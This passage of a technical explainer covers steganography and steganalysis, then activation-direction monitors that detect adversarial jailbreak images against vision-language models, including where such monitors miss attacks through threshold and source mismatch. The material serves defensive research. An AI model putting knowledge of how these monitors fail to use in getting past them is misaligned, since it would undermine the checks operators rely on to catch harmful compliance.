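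| First difference in the cover | Cost of making it smaller | Cost of making it larger |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 90 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 |

HUGO changes each chosen pixel in the direction that gives the lower distortion. Differences of 90 therefore tend to become 91, and those of 91 tend to become 92, while few move the other way. At other values, increases and decreases roughly cancel out.

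Suppose a cover has 1,000 differences at each value around the edge, and the embedding changes a tenth of them. Suppose also that every changed difference of 90 or 91 moves outwards, while changes to other values go up or down equally often.

| Difference | 88 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stego | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,000 |

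In a real image each pixel belongs to many triples, so the pattern is noisier. But there is no reason to expect a step at exactly 90 in the histogram of an unaltered photograph, and a steganalyst who knows HUGO's settings knows where to look for one.

The flaw was easy to fix by setting T = 255. Differences in an 8-bit image never exceed 255, so the model then has no edge inside the possible range. With this setting, the four bins gave a P_E of 0.498, which is close to guessing. The feature space grows from about 12 million dimensions to 267 million, but embedding remains practical because each change still affects at most 64 features. Holub and colleagues therefore used T = 255 for HUGO in their own comparisons.

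They ran into a similar problem while designing an algorithm for JPEG images. Like Modified Matrix Embedding, their algorithm starts from an uncompressed image and bases its costs on the rounding errors. A coefficient exactly halfway between two whole numbers has a cost of zero whichever way it is rounded. In a block of 64 coefficients, these ties occur mostly at four positions, where the transform always produces rational numbers.

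The embedder therefore packed its changes into those four positions, and features that describe each position separately exposed them. For images saved at JPEG quality 95, the detection error levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent for small and medium payloads, when it should have risen towards 50 per cent as the message became shorter. Forbidding changes to the ties at those positions removed most of the artefact, although Holub and colleagues call this solution makeshift.

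### An embedder fitted too closely to one detector

The second case in the study by Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub is more serious for embedders. It concerns the JPEG version of MOD, in which a computer searches for the embedding costs that make a classifier's task hardest. They compared it, with both algorithms carrying 0.10 bpac, to nsF5, an older variant of F5 that gives every nonzero coefficient the same cost and never changes a zero.

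| Algorithm | P_E on the features used to optimise MOD | P_E on a slightly enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| nsF5 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

MOD was far more secure than nsF5 on the features used in the search. On the enlarged set, a detector could separate MOD's stego images from covers almost perfectly, while nsF5 was fairly hard to detect. The enlarged set was effective against MOD in particular rather than better overall, since the detection error on nsF5 more than doubled.

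This supports the claim that matching one detector's features can help another detector. An embedder who compared the two algorithms using only the first column would have picked the one that soon failed. Holub and colleagues draw the same lesson about optimised schemes in general, which "may, paradoxically, end up being more detectable" when the steganalyst works outside the model.

HUGO and MOD failed to very different degrees, probably because of how closely each was tied to its features. HUGO's hand-made weights steer changes into rough areas, where many kinds of detector have trouble finding them, but the search behind MOD did not. Two examples are not enough to confirm this explanation, especially as HUGO works on pixels and MOD on JPEG coefficients.

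Matching an incomplete feature space can make an embedder easier to detect, but it doesn't always. Changing one setting removed the artefact at the edge of HUGO's model, and HUGO kept its advantage over ±1 embedding even against much richer features. The outcome depends on where the model pushes the changes, and the embedder can't find this out by testing on the features she has just matched.

### Costs that do not come from a detector's features

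Embedders responded by looking for costs that didn't depend on any particular feature set. In 2012 Holub and Fridrich introduced WOW ("wavelet obtained weights"), which estimates how predictable the image is around each pixel. It applies three filters that respond to variation in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. For each filter k, it calculates a suitability ξ_k, which is high where the filter finds strong variation, and then sets the cost of changing the pixel to

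ρ = 1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂ + 1/ξ₃.

If all three suitabilities are 10, as they might be in foliage, the embedding cost is 0.3. If one of them falls to 0.1 because the pixel lies on a clean edge, the cost rises to 10.2, so one predictable direction is enough to make it high. HUGO has no equivalent rule, so it embeds in the pillar edges that WOW avoids.

UNIWARD ("universal wavelet relative distortion"), by Holub and colleagues, applies the same idea in a simpler form that also works for JPEG images. Let W_i(X) be the filter outputs for the cover image, over all positions and all three directions, and W_i(Y) those for the stego image. The distortion is the sum of their relative changes:

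D(X, Y) = Σ |W_i(X) − W_i(Y)| / (σ + |W_i(X)|).

With σ = 1, a change of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the distortion where the cover's output is 0, but 0.024 where it is 20. For JPEG images, the embedder calculates how changing a coefficient would alter the decompressed pixels, then applies the same formula to those pixels.

S-UNIWARD, the pixel version, was about as secure as WOW on BOSSbase, and both were clearly harder to detect than HUGO with T = 255. But a version of HUGO that accounts for interactions between neighbouring changes came close to S-UNIWARD at large payloads. Some of HUGO's weakness may therefore have come from treating changes as independent rather than from basing its costs on a detector's features. J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version, was much harder to detect than nsF5 and a newer competitor at all three quality settings tested.

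But UNIWARD had its own flaw at first. Holub and colleagues included the constant σ only to avoid dividing by zero, and set it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that value, filter outputs of 0.01 and 0.1 give costs that differ by a factor of ten, although both come from a nearly smooth area. With σ = 1, the costs differ by less than a tenth. The original setting produced narrow streaks in which pixels alternated between very likely and very unlikely to change, even in parts of the image that varied gradually.

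A set of 34,671 features did not reveal the streaks, because it pools statistics from the whole image. Holub and colleagues therefore designed 63 features to look for them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run UNIWARD's cost calculation on the suspect image and estimate how likely each pixel was to change. A hidden message alters the image so little that the estimates are nearly the same as for the cover.
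2. Sort pairs of horizontal neighbours into three groups. In one group both pixels were unlikely to change, in another both were likely to, and in the third only one of them was.
3. Subtract the pixels in each pair, and replace any difference beyond −10 or 10 with that limit.
4. Count how often each of the 21 possible differences occurs in each group, which gives 3 × 21 = 63 features.

The pairs that were unlikely to change serve as a reference for the others. If the image holds a message, large differences become more common in the groups that embedding affects. The steganalyst doesn't need to know the true payload for this, and Holub and colleagues used 0.4 bpp in the first step throughout.

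| σ | 63 targeted features | 34,671 general features |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

As with HUGO, changing one setting repaired the flaw. But UNIWARD was not designed to match a detector's features, so an embedder can leave a distinctive trace even without such matching. The general detector had more than 500 times as many features but did not reveal the flaw, since its error was the same before and after the repair.

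UNIWARD's designers also used detectors to choose its settings, picking σ = 1 and the filters by measuring detection errors on BOSSbase. This ties the design to the detectors much more loosely than in MOD, since it involves a handful of options instead of a full search, but it can still favour choices that suit one collection of photographs. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) tested WOW, S-UNIWARD, MiPOD and another algorithm, HILL, on two other versions of the collection and found that their ranking changed with the source of the images. It warns that designs tuned to one image set may be far from the best choice on others.

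### Costs from a statistical model of the image

Another group of methods starts from a model of the image's noise and calculates how well the best possible detector could detect the hidden message. Fridrich and Kodovský proposed one in 2013 that uses a multivariate Gaussian model. The model treats the noise in each pixel as an independent draw from a bell curve, whose width the embedder estimates from the surrounding area. Vahid Sedighi, Rémi Cogranne and Fridrich extended the approach in 2016 with MiPOD ("minimizing the power of optimal detector").

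Suppose that a cover pixel takes the value m with probability p(m), and that the embedder raises it by one with probability β and lowers it by one with the same probability. The pixel in the stego image then has the distribution

q(m) = (1 − 2β) p(m) + β p(m − 1) + β p(m + 1).

The difference q − p is approximately β times the second derivative of p. For a bell curve with a standard deviation s well above 1, the average squared difference, relative to p, comes to about 2β²/s⁴. A detector that knows the exact model can combine this evidence from all the pixels, so the embedder chooses the probabilities β_i that minimise

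Σ β_i² / s_i⁴

while leaving enough changes to carry the message. The fourth power strongly favours noisy areas. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one place and 6 in another, the same probability of a change gives the detector 81 times as much evidence in the first place as in the second.

This protects the embedder against every detector if the model is correct, but a real photograph does not quite fit the model. *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* (Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas, 2025) uses the same kind of model and points out that filling in missing colours and shrinking an image make the noise in neighbouring pixels related, so independent bell curves are only an approximation. The embedder has replaced an incomplete set of features with an incomplete description of the noise, and a steganalyst can still look for whatever that description omits.

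Neural networks that learn directly from the pixels have found such gaps. In 2021 Yassine Yousfi, Jan Butora and Fridrich showed that these networks can recognise some JPEG stego images from a handful of changes, sometimes just one. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues report that, for the same images and type of network, J-MiPOD (the JPEG version of MiPOD) leaves such local traces and J-UNIWARD does not. Detectors based on large feature sets average over the whole image, which hides the effect of a few unusual pixels, whereas a neural network can pass an extreme value from one small area through to its final decision.

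## Rich models and ensemble classifiers in steganalysis

In 2010 HUGO's distortion function covered almost 12 million features, while the detectors in common use had between about 500 and 1,300. In *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, Kodovský and Fridrich (2011) argued that steganalysts, like embedders, had to use many more features. Feature sets had stayed small because larger ones took longer to train on and increased the risk that a classifier would learn accidental patterns. Over the next two years Kodovský and Fridrich, partly with Vojtěch Holub, overcame both problems. They combined many small feature sets into very large ones, called rich models, and trained on them with an ensemble classifier, which combines many simple classifiers that each use only some of the features.

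### Building a rich model

The best-known example is the spatial rich model (SRM), which Fridrich and Kodovský (2012), in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, designed for images stored as pixels. It is a union of submodels, and the steganalyst computes each submodel in the same way:

1. Predict every pixel from its neighbours with a high-pass filter and keep the residual, the gap between pixel and prediction.
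2. Divide the residuals by a step q and round them to whole numbers.
3. Replace anything beyond −T or T with that limit.
4. Count how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs (the co-occurrences).
5. Add together the counts of combinations that ought to be equally common in photographs.

A scaled-down submodel is simple enough to work out by hand. In this example, a row of nine pixels brightens steadily: 100, 110, 121, 131, 140, 150, 160, 171, 180. The filter predicts each pixel as the average of its two neighbours, so the residual, doubled to avoid fractions, is z_{j−1} − 2z_j + z_{j+1}. The parameters are q = 3 and T = 1, and Alice raises the third pixel from 121 to 122.

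| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover residual | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Divided by 3 and rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stego residual | 2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Divided by 3 and rounded | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

No residual here is large enough for the limit in the third step to change it. A residual of 7 would round to 2, which the limit would reduce to 1.

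Three possible values give nine pairs of neighbours. A photograph is still plausible after being mirrored or turned into a negative, so the pairs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) should be about equally common, and the steganalyst can add their counts together. This step, called symmetrisation, reduces the nine pairs to four features.

| Pattern | Cover | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Both values zero | 5 | 3 |
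| One value zero | 1 | 2 |
| Two equal nonzero values | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposite values | 0 | 1 |

SPAM would have recorded nothing in this row before or after the change, because it only records differences of up to 3 between neighbouring pixels, and the differences here are all between 9 and 12.

The real submodels use T = 2 and runs of four neighbouring residuals, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Symmetrisation reduces these to 169. A 512 by 512 pixel image has about 260,000 such runs in each direction, or roughly 1,500 per feature. The steganalyst therefore avoids the mostly empty features that HUGO's designers could tolerate.

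Some submodels use the output of a single linear filter. Each has 338 features, made by joining two sets of 169, typically one for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical. Other submodels apply several filters to the same pixel and keep only the smallest or the largest result. Taking the negative of an image swaps the smallest and largest results, so symmetrisation works differently for these submodels and leaves 325 features in each.

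| Type of submodel | Submodels | Features in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear filter | 17 | 338 | 5,746 |
| Smallest or largest of several | 89 | 325 | 28,925 |
| Full SRM | 106 | | 34,671 |

Most filters appear three times, each time with a different step q. A small step distinguishes among small residuals, while a large one also distinguishes among the larger residuals found in textured areas. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a collection of code from Fridrich's laboratory at Binghamton University, also includes a version with one step per filter and 12,753 features in total.

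### Why the filters need to differ

The rich model gets its 34,671 features from several filters rather than from one enlarged submodel. Raising T from 2 to 4 in a single submodel would increase the number of combinations from 625 to 6,561, but most of the new ones are rare and hard to learn from. A new filter adds a few hundred features that occur often in ordinary photographs, and it may reveal changes where the existing filters predict badly.

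One of SRM's filters multiplies a pixel by −4, the four pixels that touch its sides by 2, and the four at its corners by −1. Suppose the pixel lies beside a sharp vertical edge, so that it and everything to its left have the value 20 and everything to its right has the value 120. The side pixels contribute 2 × (20 + 20 + 20 + 120) = 360, the corners −(20 + 20 + 120 + 120) = −280 and the pixel itself −80, so the residual is 0. If Alice raises the pixel by one, the residual becomes −4. A horizontal filter predicts this pixel badly because it averages 20 and 120. Other filters suit other content. For example, a filter based on third differences gives zero wherever brightness follows a parabola, whereas the second-difference filter in the worked example gives zero only where brightness follows a straight line.

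Using diverse filters also limits what an embedder gains by protecting one kind of statistic. She can preserve the statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels, as HUGO tries to do, but her changes must also escape detection by filters that combine pixels in dozens of other ways.

In 2011, Kodovský and Fridrich tested a forerunner of SRM on HUGO. They trained an ensemble classifier on its 14,580 features, which came from filters of several orders, and compared it with a support vector machine trained on 1,234 older features. On 9,074 photographs from BOSSbase, at payloads up to 0.5 bpp, the ensemble with the larger feature set had a clearly lower error. The comparison changed both the features and the classifier, but most of the gain must come from the features, since ensembles are not generally more accurate than support vector machines on the same data.

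Fridrich and Kodovský tested the full SRM on HUGO, ±1 embedding and an edge-adaptive algorithm. They also tried building the model from selected submodels to get the most accuracy from a given number of features. They report that detection saturates as the model grows, so the last thousands of features contribute much less than the first. Most later feature sets in DDE Lab's collection are smaller than SRM, with 8,000, 12,600, 12,870 and 17,000 features, and their designers concentrated on what to measure rather than on adding features.

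An error in the collection also suggests how redundant these models are. In July 2014 the laboratory corrected its code for a 22,510-feature JPEG model from 2012, because some groups of features had always been zero. The same fault would probably have made a detector with 686 features noticeably less accurate.

### Rich models for JPEG images

The JPEG models count combinations of DCT coefficients instead of pixel residuals. Neighbours can be coefficients within one block or at the same position in different blocks. The first large set, from 2011, used 300 pairings. With T = 4, each pairing gives 9² = 81 counts, and the steganalyst computes each count twice, for a total of 2 × 300 × 81 = 48,600 features.

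The second computation comes from Cartesian calibration. The steganalyst decompresses the image, cuts off a few rows and columns, and compresses it again, so that the new blocks straddle the old ones. This removes much of the pattern that embedding left in the original blocks but barely changes the picture. The features of the shifted copy therefore roughly estimate the cover's features. Symmetrisation later made the JPEG models more compact, and Kodovský and Fridrich's 2012 set has 22,510 features, including calibration. A steganalyst can also decompress a JPEG image and apply SRM's filters to its pixels. DDE Lab's combined set includes both kinds of features, for a total of 22,510 + 12,753 = 35,263.

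Such sensitive features also react to differences unrelated to hidden messages. DDE Lab warns users not to compute the features of covers with one version of its older JPEG code and those of stego images with another. The two versions compress images slightly differently, so the classifier would partly learn to recognise the software, and the measured detection error would be too low.

### How the ensemble classifier works

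Each member of the ensemble is a Fisher linear discriminant, one of the oldest classifiers in statistics. Let m_c and m_s be the average feature vectors of the covers and the stego images, and let C_c and C_s be their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary and how they move together. The discriminant projects the features onto the vector

v = (C_c + C_s)⁻¹ (m_s − m_c)

and compares the result with a threshold. If embedding shifts two unrelated features by the same amount, but one varies four times as much as the other (in variance), that feature gets a quarter of the weight.

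With all 34,671 features, each covariance matrix has about 600 million distinct entries. If the steganalyst has 5,000 covers and 5,000 stego images to train on, she cannot even invert the sum of the matrices, because the images span at most 10,000 of the 34,671 dimensions. For 2,000 features there are about two million entries, and the calculation is both possible and fast. The ensemble therefore trains many discriminants on small random subsets of the features:

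1. Draw pairs of a cover and its stego image at random from the training set, putting each pair back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the training set.
2. Choose k of the d features at random.
3. Compute the discriminant for these features on the sample, and set its threshold where it makes the fewest errors.
4. Let it classify the pairs that the sample happened to omit.
5. Repeat with a new sample and new features until there are L discriminants.

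Each discriminant votes "cover" or "stego" on a new image, and the majority decides the class. Kodovský and Fridrich used k between about 300 and 3,000 and L between 30 and 150.

The fourth step lets the steganalyst estimate the error without a separate test set. When she draws N times with replacement from N pairs, she misses a given pair with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37 per cent. With 149 discriminants, about 55 have not trained on a given pair. These discriminants classify the pair's images by majority vote, and the share of mistakes over all images is the out-of-bag error. The steganalyst adds discriminants until this error stops falling, then repeats the process for other values of k and keeps the value with the lowest error. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub automated these choices in their 2012 version of the ensemble.

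With d = 48,600, k = 2,000 and L = 149, each feature enters about six discriminants on average, and only about 0.2 per cent of the features enter none. But random selection can dilute a small set of good features. Kodovský and Fridrich combined the 548 CC-PEV features with another older set of 648 and their own 48,600, for a total of 49,796. A random subset of 2,000 would have contained only about 22 CC-PEV features, so they also tried an ensemble in which every discriminant received 300 CC-PEV features.

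Voting helps most when the discriminants make different mistakes. If 149 discriminants were each right 60 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Real ensembles are far less accurate than this on difficult payloads, because their discriminants train on overlapping images and on features that all measure the same changes. In Kodovský and Fridrich's tests, the error levelled off quickly as the number of discriminants, L, grew.

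### Accuracy and training time

Kodovský and Fridrich compared the ensemble with a Gaussian support vector machine, which can produce curved decision boundaries, using 6,500 JPEG images and the embedding algorithm nsF5.

| Features | Ensemble | Support vector machine, one setting | Support vector machine, full search for settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 548 | 70 seconds | 250 seconds | 8 hours |
| 48,600 | 30 minutes | 7.5 hours | More than a month |

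The ensemble's times are for a single value of k. Searching over k would multiply them, but the support vector machine requires a search over two parameters instead of one. For a fixed k, the time needed to train the discriminants does not depend on d.

DDE Lab describes the main advantages of the ensemble as "Speed. Period." It tells users of its code to expect about the accuracy of a linear support vector machine or slightly better, and possibly a little less than that of a Gaussian one where the best boundary is curved. Ensembles still improved detection, because their speed let steganalysts use features and training sets that had been too large before.

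Chaumont and Kouider (2012) tried to improve the ensemble's vote in *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers with Boosting by Regression, and Post-Selection of Features*. They used regression to weight the members' votes and selected among each member's features after training.

### Many classifiers, one direction

An ensemble of 149 classifiers may seem to confront an embedder with 149 separate obstacles, but it can amount to only one. Let f be the vector of all d features. Member i uses only k of them, but one can write its weights as a vector v_i of length d by putting zeros everywhere else. Its score is v_i · f − t_i, where t_i is its threshold. The average of the L scores is

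(1/L) Σ (v_i · f − t_i) = w · f − t, where w = (1/L) Σ v_i and t = (1/L) Σ t_i.

Any average of linear scores, weighted or unweighted, is therefore a single linear score with one direction w and one threshold t.

For example, take three members and four features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Score for f = (2, 1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
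| Member 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Averaging the three scores gives 1.4, and so does applying the averaged weights once.

A majority vote is different, because it ignores how far each score lies from its threshold. If three members score 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9 relative to their thresholds, two vote "stego", although the average is −0.2. The vote can therefore produce a boundary with bends in it. *Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* shows that a single regularised linear classifier can perform as well as the ensemble, which challenges steganalysts' assumption that the bends helped. One way to regularise the classifier is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which makes the matrix invertible and keeps the weights from growing too large.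 The random subsets in the ensemble appear to serve mainly as regularisation too.

Cogranne and Fridrich (2015), in *Modeling and Extending the Ensemble Classifier for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, reached the same conclusion by statistically modelling the scores of the ensemble's members. They replaced the majority vote with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed scores are for a stego image than for a cover. The resulting detector was linear and as accurate as the original.

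A short calculation explains why. Put the L scores in a vector s, and suppose that they follow a multivariate bell curve with mean a for covers and b for stego images, and with the same covariance matrix C for both. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

½ (s − a)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − a) − ½ (s − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − b) = (b − a)ᵀ C⁻¹ s + constant.

The quadratic terms in s cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the scores. Each score is itself a weighted sum of the features, so the whole detector is again one direction and one threshold.

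In practice, the test is useful because it gives a formula for setting the false-alarm rate, which a majority vote does not. If the combined scores of covers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of covers and a threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1 per cent. These rates hold only for covers like those in the training set, so a source mismatch can still raise the false-alarm rate.

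To evade a linear detector with 34,671 features, the embedder has to meet only one condition, which is to keep w · f below t. Changes to the features that are perpendicular to w don't affect the score, and there are 34,670 independent directions of that kind. Increasing L from 50 to 150 makes w a steadier estimate of the best direction but doesn't add a second condition. Evasion is hard mainly because the embedder can't set the features one by one. Changing a pixel alters residuals in most of the 106 submodels at once, and she still has to fit her message into the image.

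### Using the embedder's own probabilities

SRM counts every run of residuals equally, but an embedder such as HUGO or WOW changes some pixels far more often than others. Steganalysts call the probabilities that each pixel is changed the selection channel. A steganalyst who knows the embedding algorithm can estimate these probabilities from the suspect image, as in the 63-feature attack on the early version of UNIWARD.

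Denemark, Fridrich and Holub (2014) exploited the same flaw with 1,183 features in *Further study on the security of S-UNIWARD*. Later that year, Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) built the idea into SRM in *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*. Their model, maxSRM, has the same filters and 34,671 features, but each run of four residuals adds its largest probability of change to the count instead of 1.

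| Location | Probabilities of change | Added by SRM | Added by maxSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Gravel | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |

The run from the gravel now counts twenty times as much as the run from the sky, so unchanged parts of the image no longer outweigh the parts where the message probably is.

Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues tested maxSRM on three content-adaptive algorithms and found that even imprecise estimates of each pixel's probability of being changed could improve detection substantially. This matters because the steganalyst usually has to guess the payload, which affects all the probabilities. They also found that overly adaptive algorithms seemed more vulnerable than those that spread their changes more evenly.

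Suppose Alice has to change 5,000 of an image's 250,000 pixels. She could pack the changes into the 10,000 roughest pixels, changing half of them, or spread the changes over 100,000 pixels, changing only 5 per cent. For a detector that treats all pixels alike, the change rate is 2 per cent either way, so Alice may as well use the roughest ones. But a detector that accounts for her preference for rough pixels can concentrate on those 10,000, where the changes are densest. Embedders therefore have to balance avoiding smooth areas against making their choice of pixels predictable.

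The weights in maxSRM are somewhat crude because a residual depends on several pixels, not only the central one. With the filter z_{j−1} − 2z_j + z_{j+1}, suppose that the central pixel never changes but each neighbour goes up by one with probability 0.2 and down by one with probability 0.2. The residual still moves by 0.64 on average. *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features* (Denemark, Fridrich and Comesaña-Alfaro, 2016) proposed using this expected movement as the weight, which improved detection of four modern algorithms.

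Changing one coefficient in a JPEG image affects all 64 pixels of its block, so the steganalyst has to work out how probable coefficient changes would alter the pixel residuals. Denemark, Boroumand and Fridrich (2016) extended the method to JPEG images in *Steganalysis Features for Content-Adaptive JPEG Steganography*. They wrote that classifiers using information about the selection channel were the most accurate detectors of content-adaptive steganography at the time.

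### From hand-made features to neural networks

A rich model resembles a small neural network. Its filters act as a convolutional layer, and its rounding and truncation act as a simple non-linear function. Its counts correspond to an average over the image, and its classifier corresponds to the final layer. The steganalyst trains only that final layer and designs the rest by hand, but a convolutional neural network can learn all the layers together, so its filters adapt to the changes that a particular embedder makes.

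Ordinary image-recognition networks were poorly suited to steganalysis. They average neighbouring values early on, because the exact value of one pixel rarely matters for recognising a dog. This averaging weakens or erases the evidence a steganalyst needs. If Alice changes one pixel in a block of four by 1, the average moves by only 0.25, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The first successful networks for steganalysis therefore borrowed from rich models. One started training from SRM's filters and limited their outputs to a fixed range, much as SRM does with T. It outperformed an ensemble classifier that used maxSRM. *Statistical Steganalysis of Images*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, also reports a network that outperformed a rich model combined with an ensemble.

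SRNet, by Mehdi Boroumand, Mo Chen and Fridrich, dropped the hand-made filters. Its first layers keep the image at full resolution, which preserves faint noise until the network can separate it from the picture. The same architecture can detect data hidden in pixel values or in JPEG images.

Networks need many more training images than an ensemble of linear discriminants, and short messages give them little to learn from. In 2021 Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich addressed this by first training SRNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of ordinary photographs. The network learned to detect J-UNIWARD at payloads between 0.4 and 0.6 bpac, where the traces are fairly strong. A steganalyst can then continue the training with her own images, embedding algorithm and payload. Researchers have since used this network, JIN-SRNet, as a starting point for detecting messages and estimating their length.

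Neural networks were still the standard tool in image steganalysis in 2025, when Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas studied how unusual noise in a few pixels affects them. Like detectors built on hand-made features, a network trained on one source of photographs can fail on another, and it detects best the algorithms it was trained on. It is harder to find out why a network flags an image. With SRM, a steganalyst can test the submodels one at a time to see which filters respond to an embedder, as Fridrich and Kodovský did.

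Butora raises this last problem in a doctoral dissertation and, for some images, uses a statistical model of JPEG compression instead. At the highest quality settings, compression rounds the DCT coefficients so finely that the decompressed pixels, before their own final rounding, are still close to their original whole-number values. At quality 100 the typical distance is about 0.29. Each change to a coefficient pushes the 64 pixels of its block further from whole numbers, regardless of which algorithm made the change or how carefully it chose the location, so even a very short message becomes detectable. This detector doesn't need examples from the embedder, but it works only on images that have never been compressed at a lower quality setting, and an embedder can avoid it by using one.

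## Activation-direction monitors for vision-language models

Steganalysts had to invent every feature they used, while the designer of an activation monitor starts with too many activation values to handle and has to choose which to keep. Since 2024, published monitors have ranged from a single projection in one layer to a classifier that uses selected values from many layers.

### NEARSIDE: one projection

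Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, kept one number. Their monitor, NEARSIDE, looks for adversarial images, which carry small, calculated changes that make a model comply with harmful requests. It learns from pairs, each made up of a benign image and an adversarial version of it, with the same question. Let b_i and a_i be the activations for pair i at the last token in the last layer. The direction is the average difference between them,

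D = (1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i).

Dividing D by its length gives w, and the score of a new input is the projection w · e. The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs. Since the benign and adversarial groups are the same size, the threshold lies halfway between their average scores.

The following example has two training pairs and invented activations of three numbers each.

| | Benign activation | Score | Adversarial activation | Score |
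|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 3 | (7, 2, 1) | 6 |
| Pair 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 4 | (6, 1, 4) | 7 |

The differences are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), so D = (2, 1, 2). Its length is 3, so w = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The benign activation in pair 1 scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 3 = 3. The threshold is (3 + 4 + 6 + 7) / 4 = 5. A new input with activation (7, 0, 2) scores 6, so the monitor flags it.

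This direction is cruder than the Fisher discriminants in a steganalyst's ensemble because it ignores how much each number varies from input to input. With 500 training pairs, Huang and colleagues could hardly have estimated how all 4,096 numbers vary, separately and together.

Huang and colleagues tested NEARSIDE on two models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, using three test sets of 500 pairs for each model. The attacks in each set were based on different harmful text: rejected answers from a human-preference dataset (HH-RLHF), derogatory sentences (D-corpus), or harmful requests and answers (Harm-Data). The researchers kept a pair only if two other AI models agreed that the answer was harmless with the benign image and harmful with the adversarial one. The training pairs came from HH-RLHF. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

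| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Adversarial images caught (recall) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-RLHF | 84.4% | 78.2% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA | D-corpus | 94.0% | 88.4% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 71.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-RLHF | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 81.1% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These results were good for 2024. JailGuard, an earlier method that alters the image in several ways and compares the model's answers, reached 46 to 58 per cent accuracy on the same sets, where guessing gives 50. It also requires the model to generate several complete answers for each input, while NEARSIDE took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA.

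On Harm-Data, however, NEARSIDE missed more than half of the attacks on LLaVA, mostly because the threshold was too high. Huang and colleagues found that moving it to −13 would have raised recall to 87.6 per cent, with about 7 per cent false alarms. The same problem can occur in the three-number example. Suppose that another source supplies a benign input with the activation (1, 1, 0) and an adversarial one with (3, 2, 2). Their scores are 1 and 4, as far apart as in the training pairs, but both fall below the threshold of 5. Steganalysts face the same kind of source mismatch. Huang and colleagues found the better threshold by looking at the test scores, which an operator would not have in advance.

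Detection also depends on how much the image was changed, much as it depends on payload in steganalysis. The adversarial images used in training could differ from the originals by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. In a smaller test on LLaVA with D-corpus, NEARSIDE detected 70 of 100 images when changes were limited to 16 levels, 89 when the limit was 64, and 98 when there was no limit.

### HiddenDetect: refusal words in several layers

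HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues, builds its direction from words that models use when they refuse, whereas NEARSIDE needs examples of attacks to find its direction. The researchers collected a model's answers to harmful requests with images and listed the most frequent refusal words. Then they converted the activations in every layer into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and added any refusal-related words among the top five to the list. They repeated this until few new words turned up. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "unfortunately" and word fragments such as "shouldn".

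The refusal vector r has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other. For a layer whose activation gives the word scores h, the refusal strength is the cosine

F = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖).

Suppose the vocabulary had only four words: "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "here". The refusal vector would be (1, 1, 0, 0).

| Word scores h | h · r | Length of h | F |
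|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 6 | 5 | 0.85 |
| (1, 2, 4, 2) | 3 | 5 | 0.42 |

HiddenDetect works with words, but it still depends on a direction in activation space. A model calculates the score of each word as the projection of the activation onto a fixed vector for that word, u_v · e. Adding the scores of the 20 refusal words therefore gives

h · r = Σ u_v · e = (Σ u_v) · e,

which is the projection of the activation onto the sum of 20 word vectors. Dividing by the length of h then corrects for activations that produce large scores for all words.

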